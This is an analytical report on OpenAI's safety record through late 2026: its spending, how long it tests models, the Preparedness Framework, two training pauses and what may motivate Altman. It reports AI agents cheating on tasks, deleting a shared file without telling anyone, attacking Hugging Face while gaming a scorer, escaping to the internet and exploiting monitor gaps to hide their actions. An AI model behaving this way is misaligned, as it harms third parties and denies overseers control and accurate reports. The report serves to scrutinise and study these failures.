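The total depends on what counts as safety. In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to protecting essential American services from cyberattacks. Adding the resilience grants, the research on children and the $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project brings the total for OpenAI and its Foundation to about $1.14 billion. Counting only grants devoted to aligning AI leaves the $7.5 million, about 150 times less. Both counts are defensible, because hospitals do need protection from hackers, but that protection will not make a superintelligence do what people want.

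The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that the $1 billion for cyberdefence consists of AI tools, training and technical help, so it is also not all cash. The total for such a gift depends on whether the company values its products at the price customers pay or at the much lower cost of providing them.

Spending inside OpenAI is even harder to measure, because researchers there need chips as much as salaries. A team could have plenty of money for salaries but too little compute to test its ideas, which is close to what members of the Superalignment team described when they asked about their promised 20%. Much of the work also serves both safety and product development. If engineers train a coding agent not to delete the tests it is supposed to pass, the agent becomes both safer and easier to sell. An accountant could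 assign the cost to either category or split it between them.

OpenAI could settle some of this by publishing the share of its compute that goes to alignment research and defining what it counts as such. Competitors might learn something from the figure, but they can learn more about where OpenAI stands from the internal perplexity scores it has already published. Until OpenAI publishes that share, outsiders have to rely on indirect measures such as staff departures, the committee's two formal delays and the size of grants.

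The Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre co-founded, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies on safety. In December 2025 the panel gave OpenAI a C+, the same as Anthropic and slightly better than Google DeepMind's C. The panel relied on public documents and companies' survey answers, so a company could raise its grade by disclosing more, even if its safety work stayed the same.

### How often do the models cheat?

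Tests of the models avoid that problem because they measure behaviour. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent finds a way to appear successful without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

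Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 such scenarios several times each and averaged how often each model cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The worst model, an older one from Google, cheated in 62.8%.

The difference between OpenAI and Anthropic is less certain than it looks, because a few runs can change a low score a lot. A model that cheated in one of five runs on one scenario, and never on the other 24, would score exactly 0.8%. Faisal gives the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, as 1.2% to 7.8%. But OpenAI's models took the first four places, so its lead is unlikely to be luck.

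Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, is also a co-founder and the chief technical adviser of Gray Swan, according to his Datadog speaker biography, *Zico Kolter*. Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers. It says that it pays for the public tests itself and follows a written policy on conflicts of interest. Nothing suggests that it favoured OpenAI, and Google's newest models were among the best in another of its tests, which measures whether agents can be hijacked by instructions hidden in the material they read. But Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. A similar result from a laboratory without ties to OpenAI would be more convincing.

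Any test of this kind can also miss cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute uses an AI monitor to read a model's reasoning and actions and label any cheating. The institute treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may overlook some cases.

Even a perfectly accurate score would be weak evidence of how much OpenAI invests in safety. The company might have achieved it through years of expensive research or one cheap improvement in how it grades its models during training. Customers dislike agents that delete their files, so OpenAI would have a reason to reduce cheating even if nobody there worried about superintelligence. A more capable model can also complete more tasks honestly, so it has less need to cheat.

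The score does show that OpenAI can get good results on a problem it takes seriously. In July, its agents attacked Hugging Face while looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer of a cybersecurity test, which is reward hacking on a far more dangerous scale. Four months later, OpenAI released the model with the lowest cheating rate on ordinary tasks. That is probably real progress. However, the agents in July included unreleased models, and Gray Swan tests only models it can access.

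The test does not measure how much OpenAI does about systems that do not exist yet. A company could reach 0.8% by moving researchers from long-term problems to its current models, which is roughly the approach Altman and Brockman defended in 2024. If Leike and Sutskever were right that present methods will fail on superintelligence, OpenAI could keep getting excellent scores until those methods failed.

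## Has OpenAI released models faster than it could test them?

At times it probably has. OpenAI spent about six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Fourteen months later, it gave the most important safety tests of GPT-4o only about a week, and by April 2025 some outside testers had only days to test a new model. In 2026 OpenAI released models more often, but it also halted training twice after AI agents escaped from its test environments. It had not released the models mainly responsible, so the danger arose during training and testing.

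### Learning from release

OpenAI did not always rely on iterative deployment, its policy of learning from each model it releases. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of plausible English, but held back the full model for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published a small version first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it had still found no strong evidence of misuse. In 2020 OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers and gave customers access over the internet, which let it watch for abuse and cut off the people responsible.

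OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains why the company changed its mind. It used to imagine AGI arriving in one jump, from systems that solve toy problems to a system that changes the world. The only way to prepare for that would be to practise by treating weak systems as more dangerous than they look, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. It now expects AGI to be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, where each model is a good guide to the next and millions of users find problems that no laboratory would have thought to test for. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) describes the resulting belief that getting AI into many people's hands quickly was the best way to reach a safe future.

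This works well for mistakes that OpenAI can undo. If a model gives bad tax advice, some users lose money, the company hears about it and improves the next version. It works badly if a single mistake could be so severe that nobody gets to apply the lesson. Suppose each new model had a 0.5% chance of causing an irreversible disaster. Over twenty releases, the risk would add up to nearly 10%, unless lessons from the harmless releases reduced it. But harmless releases may not reveal much about rare disasters, just as small fires don't show whether a town's fire brigade could handle a large one.

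OpenAI replies that it has never promised to release everything. It accepts that a model's risks may one day outweigh its benefits. It might then test the model only in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release what the model developed instead of the model itself. For example, a hospital could get a new antibiotic while only OpenAI had access to the model that designed it.

That answers much of the objection, but only if OpenAI can recognise a dangerous model before releasing it and progress stays gradual. If a model suddenly gained a dangerous ability, the lessons from its predecessor would no longer apply, and only tests before release could reveal the change.

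### From six months to a few days

In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had rushed the testing of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. The Preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, did its work in about a week. One employee complained that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. A member of the team said a week had been enough for the tests, but the schedule had been too tight and OpenAI was rethinking its approach. The company denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

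GPT-4o came out on 13 May 2024. Five days later, Altman and Brockman replied to Leike's complaint that safety had taken a backseat to products. In their statement, which Neowin printed in *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*, they wrote that there is "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI and that practical experience can help show the way. They also wrote that it would be fine if meeting OpenAI's safety standard delayed its releases. If the employees' account is right, GPT-4o's release date had instead limited its tests.

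Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing process told the *Financial Times* in April 2025 that staff and outside groups now had days to evaluate the latest models, compared with several months before. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the work.

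| Model | Release | Reported time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About six months | Testing, plus training to make the model safer |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About a week | Tests for catastrophic risks |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | About six weeks | Outside experts' access |
| o3 | April 2025 | Under a week for some testers, three weeks for METR | Outside evaluations |
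| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | At least 27 days | From an internal warning about its hacking ability to its release |

These figures do not all measure the same thing. GPT-4's six months included work to improve the model, while GPT-4o's week covered one set of tests. The figure for o1-preview comes from OpenAI's system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's tests and risks. According to the card, outside experts had access from early August to mid-September 2024. They were still at work when the model came out on 12 September. The *Financial Times* made the fairest comparison, because its sources described the same kind of evaluation in both periods.

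OpenAI told the newspaper that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, which reasonably explains part of the change. GPT-4's testers had to invent many of their methods as they went along, whereas later testers could run thousands of ready-made questions overnight. But ready-made tests only find the problems their designers had in mind. People have to explore the model to discover abilities nobody expected, and that takes longer.

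Fixing what testers find also takes time. OpenAI says the UK AI Security Institute sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses after examining one of its products. The company responded by changing the product, enforcing its policies differently and retraining some of the programs that screen for misuse. A week might be long enough to find such weaknesses, but hardly long enough to also fix them and check that the fixes worked.

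### When users found the faults

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and ChatGPT began to flatter people. It praised bad business ideas and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's unusually open account of what went wrong. The company had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to like flattery. The update did well in automated tests and in a small trial with users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It afterwards promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a launch.

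Defenders of iterative deployment can cite this case as support, because users spotted the fault within days and OpenAI could reverse it. But the expert testers had noticed something wrong before the public did. Another month of testing would not have helped if OpenAI still let good numbers outweigh the testers' doubts.

OpenAI has also released models before telling the public how it had tested them. It launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, on 2 February 2025 and published the system card 23 days later. A late card doesn't prove that the tests were late, but for those three weeks customers had to trust that OpenAI had done them. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. That reason is weaker than it sounds, because a model can be less capable overall than the company's best and still be better at one dangerous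 task, or easier to trick.

### How the Preparedness Framework works

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's own set of rules for testing dangerous abilities. OpenAI introduced it in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. It deals only with severe harm, such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so an update that flatters people falls outside it. In the 2025 version it works like this:

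1. Testers measure what a model can do in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and improving AI itself.
2. They compare the results with two thresholds. A "High" model could make existing ways of causing severe harm much easier, and a "Critical" one could open up entirely new ways.
3. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model it also needs them during development.
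4. A group of senior employees reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide. The board's safety committee oversees them and can overrule them.

For example, a model that could guide a beginner through making a known biological weapon would be rated High, while a model that could help an expert design a new and highly dangerous weapon would be rated Critical. The framework sets no minimum testing time, so a week is enough if the employees and leaders in the last step accept the evidence.

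The 2025 rewrite added a clause that allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that real-world risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

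Critics fear that the least careful company could set the standard for everyone. OpenAI's best defence is that one company's safeguards do little good if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. If a rival's free chatbot already explained how to make a weapon, a refusal from ChatGPT would protect few people.

That defence works for misuse but not for systems that act on their own. If a rival's agents break into a hospital's computers, OpenAI's agents are still as dangerous as before and add a second danger to the first. The framework would be safer if the clause applied only to misuse. The duty to admit any adjustment publicly is still useful, because it lets outsiders see when OpenAI has relied on the clause.

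### The GPT-6 series

OpenAI's main model generations now come closer together. GPT-4 came 33 months after GPT-3 and GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, but GPT-6 came only 13 months after GPT-5. Releases between generations have also become frequent. GPT-6 Astra and its system card came out on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for an update to two other models in the series, followed 34 days later, on 7 October. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared 41 days after that, on 17 November.

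Astra has been the hardest test of the Preparedness Framework so far. On 7 August OpenAI decided that the model might have Critical hacking ability, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office, reports that the company halted some internal activities involving the model. On 18 August a significant number of training and testing jobs involving Astra were still on hold, waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI released the model sixteen days later.

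OpenAI ultimately concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown weaknesses in a web browser and in the core of an operating system. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, criticises the company for warning about the model and then releasing it.

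The framework does not forbid this. A Critical rating calls for stronger safeguards, and OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations before opening it to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. A model that finds weaknesses can also help people repair them. But the 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI therefore had 27 days between the first warning and the release to set that standard, meet it and check that the safeguards worked. That is longer than the week GPT-4o got, but the potential harm was much greater.

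OpenAI's tests appear more thorough than before. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers attempts to trick the model, deception of users, unapproved communication between agents, and whether the model behaves better when it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research ran external evaluations. About 28 pages deal with monitorability, which is how easily people or other programs can follow what the model is doing from the reasoning it writes down. According to InfoQ, OpenAI acknowledges in the card that monitorability declined substantially. This is a serious weakness because OpenAI relies on monitors to catch misbehaviour that training has not removed.

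OpenAI's newer monitoring system partly addresses this problem because it does not depend entirely on what the model writes. Detectors first examine the model's internal activity, then pass suspicious cases to slower, more expensive AI investigators. Those investigators still read the written reasoning when it is available, so they would have less evidence if it became harder to follow.

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the release, reports the results of a test that the company built after the Hugging Face attack. It measured whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards that customers' versions have, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. This is good evidence that OpenAI had dealt with a known fault, but weaker evidence about faults that nobody had seen yet. Another of the company's research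 models escaped 17 days after the release.

### Two pauses in three months

OpenAI first paused training in late July, after the attack on Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the pause covered only some aspects of training. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August, while smaller runs continued so that researchers could check how the models behaved. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI also moved people to safety work.

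*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's own account, describes the clearest example of haste in the company's record. OpenAI opened a security investigation on 5 July after agents disrupted an internal service. It repaired the service and restarted its hacking tests within days, before the people in charge understood what the agents had been doing. The attack on Hugging Face began the same week.

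OpenAI had also given its internal tests weaker protection than its products. When researchers later reran the test with the instructions and controls that ChatGPT uses, the models' tendency to attack computer systems fell more than a hundredfold. They also estimated that the current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had good reason to test without the usual safeguards, since it wanted to know everything the models could do, but such tests need a more secure environment.

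OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the work it monitors, so every 100 chips running monitored work require about 20 more for the monitoring.

On 20 September, an agent in a test gained unauthorized internet access and contacted a public chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the problem within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. In August, OpenAI had said that staff should stop a run if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of the most serious kind of alert. OpenAI's monitoring had improved since July, but its ability to act on alerts had not kept up.

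OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for the second time in under three months, and this pause went further than the first. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for recursive self-improvement, as saying that "all inference for our most capable models remains stopped". Inference means running an existing model, so the halt covered tests as well as training. Kahn concludes that the improvements OpenAI announced in August were not enough.

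Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days, which means it ran from the day of the incident to 1 October. The public heard about it only on 25 September. According to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

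During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in widely used software, and OpenAI fixed the flaws in its own systems before resuming training. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training now takes place without internet access. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

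Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed OpenAI's internal system earlier in 2026 and found several new weaknesses. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but Reuters reported that the groups had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI says the September pause set it back against competitors, but the size of that setback is hard to measure. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, roughly a third of the time between 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, and 1 October. Some work continued on those days, but the company lost time on its most advanced models while competitors could keep working on theirs.

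### What regulators did next

Governments have mostly asked questions so far. The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It had begun the inquiry in the summer, before the September escape, under its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

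The European case may depend on whether the EU's AI Act covers tests of unreleased models. Some lawyers argue that it does not, because the Act exempts research (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). If they are right, Europe cannot regulate a model until customers have it, and the incidents of 2026 began earlier, in the laboratory.

In the United States, politicians disagree about whether to act at all. Condon quotes President Trump as saying in the week of the second pause that the country would not be "putting on brakes". Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would let the government block dangerous models, but none has become law. No regulator ordered either of OpenAI's pauses or had to approve the restart.

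### Haste beside restraint

| Date in 2026 | Releases | Warnings and pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Early July | | OpenAI restarts hacking tests within days of a security incident |
| Late July | | First training pause begins and lasts two weeks |
| 7 August | | OpenAI decides that Astra may be Critical |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | |
| 20 September | | An agent escapes; the second pause follows |
| 1 October | | Training resumes |
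| 7 October | Update to GPT-6 Sol and Luna | |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | |

The pauses are evidence of restraint, because no law required them and OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to keep going. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that demand for Astra was so high in September that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. At a staff meeting that month, Altman discussed pausing voluntarily alongside rival companies. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he thought putting safety first would have drawbacks but was worth them.

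Anthropic paused work too, halting the training of some unreleased models for several weeks over the summer, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). OpenAI's models also weren't the worst behaved. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during hacking tests, and only two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). This suggests that the whole industry was building systems faster than it learned to contain them, but it doesn't excuse OpenAI for restarting tests in July before it understood what had gone wrong.

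The pauses had little visible effect on the release schedule. After training resumed, OpenAI published the October update in six days and GPT-6.2 in less than seven weeks. The October models may have been finished before the pause. A halt in training mainly delays models that are still months from release, so its full effect may not show until 2027.

Altman described a stricter standard in September, when he told Fortune that OpenAI should not train or release a model unless it can make a credible safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that people can control and monitor the model. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and compared them with those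 used in aviation and nuclear power.

In aviation, though, a regulator judges the case and can reject it. OpenAI restarted training on its own judgement, three days after publishing its guidelines. It described the new defences publicly more than three weeks later, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The company may well have had a good case by 1 October, but nobody with the power to reject it had to review it first. Altman and Brockman's November proposal for limits on superintelligence doesn't require such a review either.

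### An automated researcher by March 2028

OpenAI has also set itself a deadline that will make testing harder. In October 2025 Altman announced that the company aimed to build an AI system that could work like a research intern by September 2026, and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He said it might fail to meet these goals. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal and was still aiming for the second.

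The second goal is close to a threshold in OpenAI's own rules. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it speeds up progress so much that, for several months in a row, a new generation of models takes about four weeks, a fifth as long as in 2024. An automated researcher need not be superhuman, but thousands of copies working day and night could plausibly meet the second condition. OpenAI therefore has a target date for something that its rules may require it to stop developing until safeguards are ready.

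If a new generation arrived every four weeks and each one got the six months of testing that GPT-4 had, six more generations would exist by the time testers finished with the first. OpenAI would have to test less, release fewer models or find a much faster way of testing.

OpenAI is counting mainly on faster testing. It expects AI models to take over most security work soon, including defence against other models. The agents that found flaws in its test environments during the September pause are an early sign that this can work. People could check those results by testing whether each way out of a sealed system worked. It would be harder to check an AI tester's report that a new model has no dangerous aims, especially if the model's written reasoning keeps getting harder to follow.

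## Do Altman's views on merging explain OpenAI's conduct?

Altman's views on merging explain only a little of OpenAI's conduct, as far as the record shows. His hope for a merge is the most natural explanation for Merge Labs, the brain-interface company that he co-founded and OpenAI invested in. It adds little to explaining OpenAI's broken compute pledge, closed safety teams and shortened tests, because commercial pressure, rivalry and Altman's way of leading could each have led to much the same conduct. His views on merging may have mattered more in 2015, when he was deciding whether to help build superhuman AI.

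### What each explanation predicts

Someone who expects people and AI to merge might worry less about keeping control of AI, want superintelligence sooner, and spend money on ways to enhance people. But the same belief could also make them cautious. In 2017 Altman wanted a merge because he expected humans and AI to fight without one, and someone who fears losing that fight has a reason to delay it until they are ready. Since the belief could lead to either haste or caution, neither is good evidence that it influenced OpenAI. Spending on human enhancement is better evidence, because a company that only wanted revenue or market share would have little reason to pay for brain interfaces that may be decades away.

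Commercial pressure would lead OpenAI to give scarce chips to products, release models when customers want them, and favour the kinds of safety that customers notice. If this pressure explains OpenAI's conduct, long-term safety work should suffer most when cash is short or a share sale is near, even if OpenAI has no serious competitors.

Rivalry and the desire for money usually lead a company to act the same way, but they are different motives. A company with no rivals could take two years over a release and still collect the revenue. If rivalry drives OpenAI, it should react to what Anthropic and Google do and be willing to slow down as long as those companies have to slow down too.

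Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two labs each score 3 points if both slow down and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0, so both race and score 1 instead of 3. A lab in this position would sincerely ask for a rule that binds everyone and would keep racing until it got one.

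The last explanation is Altman's way of leading. Several former colleagues have said that he tells people what they want to hear. Fortune (2025), citing Karen Hao's book, reports that Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who both left OpenAI in 2020, described his tactics in harsher terms, as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". A leader like this would make generous promises, later abandon them, and keep his overseers poorly informed.

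If his character is the cause, the same pattern should appear in his work outside AI, and there is some evidence that it does. Before OpenAI, Altman ran Loopt, a start-up that let people share their location by phone. Keach Hagey's biography *The Optimist* reports that senior employees twice asked Loopt's board to dismiss him, partly over a lack of transparency, although one board member denied that these attempts were serious. Altman has described himself more kindly, as too keen to avoid conflict, especially early in his career. Avoiding conflict would produce many of the same broken promises without any wish to deceive.

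### How much does a broken promise prove?

OpenAI's failure to give the Superalignment team the compute it had promised was serious, but it is weak evidence about motive. Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating beliefs in the light of evidence, shows why. Let C be the hypothesis that commercial pressure was the main reason for OpenAI's treatment of safety work, and M the hypothesis that the merge belief was. Then

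new odds of C against M = old odds × P(evidence if C) / P(evidence if M)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that C (commercial pressure) and M (Altman's expectation of a merge) are equally likely. She thinks a company chasing revenue would break such a pledge 80% of the time, and a company whose leader was relaxed about control because he expected a merge would break it 70% of the time. When she learns that the pledge was broken, the odds of C to M move from 1:1 to 8:7, and her confidence in commercial pressure rises from 50% to about 53%.

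Ten broken promises of this kind would raise her confidence to 79% only if they were independent of one another, and OpenAI's shortfalls are not. A shortage of chips and a fixed launch date could have left a research team without enough computing power, shortened a test and made a manager impatient with long-term work, all in the same spring. Critics who list many such failures may have a strong case that OpenAI neglected safety, but a longer list adds little evidence about why.

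She would learn more from evidence that the two hypotheses predict differently. Suppose she thinks a company chasing revenue has a 90% chance of having no large human enhancement programme, and a company that believed in a merge has a 45% chance of having none, since the science might not be ready. No one has reported such a programme at OpenAI. This doubles the odds in favour of commercial pressure to 16:7, raising her confidence in it to about 70%.

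Other observers would choose different numbers. The example also treats the two hypotheses as mutually exclusive, but a chief executive can both believe in a merge and need the money.

### How the explanations fit the record

The table gives rough judgements of how well each explanation fits the main events. "Possible" means the explanation allows for the event but gives no strong reason to expect it.

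| Event | Belief in a merge | Commercial pressure | Rivalry | Altman's way of leading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in Merge Labs | Expected, but on a larger scale | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Broken compute pledge | Possible | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Closed safety teams | Possible | Expected | Possible | Possible |
| Shorter tests in 2024 and 2025 | Possible | Expected | Expected | Possible |
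| Training pauses in 2026 | Possible | Surprising at first sight | Surprising | Surprising |

The investment in Merge Labs is the only event in the table that Altman's belief in a merge gives us strong reason to expect. Even so, someone with that belief and OpenAI's resources would probably have spent more.

The compute pledge probably needs two explanations. Commercial pressure can explain why OpenAI kept the chips for its products, but it doesn't fully explain why the company publicly promised so many of them. Altman's habit of pleasing people would explain the promise, as would a wish to recruit and keep safety researchers. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a digest of the *New Yorker* investigation, quotes Leike as telling the board that OpenAI was "prioritizing the product and revenue above all else". Leike saw his team's requests fail, so his view that money was the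 cause deserves more weight than an outsider's.

The team closures fit Altman's belief in a merge less well than they seem to. If he had stopped caring about control because he expected a merge, OpenAI should have cut its work on controlling AI. It closed separate teams but kept funding alignment research and monitoring. This looks more like the conduct of a company that wants safety work to be useful for its current models.

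Either commercial pressure or rivalry could explain the shorter tests. The launch date points to rivalry, because OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference in May 2024, and money alone would not have made that day so important. If OpenAI chose the date to get ahead of Google, the tests had to fit into the time left.

In June 2026 OpenAI began to describe the future of AI research as a "tandem" of humans and machines. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* treats this as a retreat from the goal of fully autonomous research. A tandem sounds a little like the "one team" in Altman's idea of a merge, but someone who simply wanted people to keep control would choose the same arrangement, and by September OpenAI was again aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028.

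### Why would OpenAI pause?

The 2026 pauses are the hardest events to explain. The merge belief fits them slightly better than the other three explanations, because someone who expects a fight with AI has a reason to delay it. A lab driven by rivalry would not be expected to stop alone, but OpenAI stopped twice. *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI also put off its stock market listing, which is odd for a company that cares only about money.

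One answer is that the hacking incidents changed what was in OpenAI's interest. Suppose that, in the game above, a lab that races before it can contain its models loses 2 points through lawsuits, lost customers and angry regulators. Racing alone now scores 2 instead of 4, less than the 3 for slowing down together. Racing against a racing rival scores −1, less than the 0 for slowing down alone. A selfish lab would now pause whatever its rival did. It would also resume once it had repaired its defences, and OpenAI did resume.

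The simpler explanation is that people at OpenAI thought it was dangerous to carry on, which they could believe without hoping for a merge. Pachocki wrote in September that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in how serious the stakes are, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Altman called the attack on Hugging Face the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Fear for the company and fear for the public would have led to the same decision in July, and the available evidence does not show which was the motive.

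Helen Toner, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 and had little reason to flatter him, called the first pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit for AI standards, was more reserved. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just "ad hoc decisions to slow down". His distinction also bears on motive, because a company that pauses only after an accident may be protecting itself, while one that commits in advance to stop at a certain point has given up some of its freedom to compete.

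### What did AI company staff ask for in July?

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 people who work at companies building the most advanced AI published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back international work on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask for a pause. They wanted the world to be able to slow AI down if it had to. One useful tool might be a way for a country to check that another's data centres had stopped training new models.

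They gave two reasons. The leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress until nobody can understand or control the results. Each company and country is also under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the first day's list on the code-sharing site GitHub, counts 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Almost a quarter of the 1,134 were anonymous. The OpenAI signers included Pachocki and Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials.

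The statement is good evidence that many people inside the labs see rivalry as the main obstacle to caution. It is not neutral evidence, because employees who blame competition don't have to blame their own managers, and people who worry about safety were more likely to sign. But the signers came from rival companies and had no obvious reason to invent a pressure that they said was making their work more dangerous. The statement contains nothing about merging with AI or enhancing people.

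### What did Altman tell his staff in October?

The most direct evidence about Altman's own reasoning comes from a staff meeting in mid-October 2026. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* revealed that he had gone through three proposals for developing superintelligence safely:

- **An international agency.** It would enforce safety standards on every leading developer. Altman favoured this option, which he had also proposed in 2023.
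- **Merged labs.** The main AI companies would combine, or pool their research in one institution that supplied models to the countries taking part. Altman called this the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, who had suggested a laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics.
- **One dominant firm.** A single developer would achieve recursive self-improvement and use the resulting wealth to deprive all others of computing power, or "melt everyone else's GPUs" (the chips that run AI).

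Altman called the last of these the "Eliezer plan", after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. "Obviously I think that one's terrible," he said, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026). The name is unfair to Yudkowsky. The Chinese technology site Huxiu notes that Yudkowsky, in a 2022 essay, gave burning all the GPUs as an example of how drastic an act it might take to stop others building dangerous AI, and explained that he was not recommending it.

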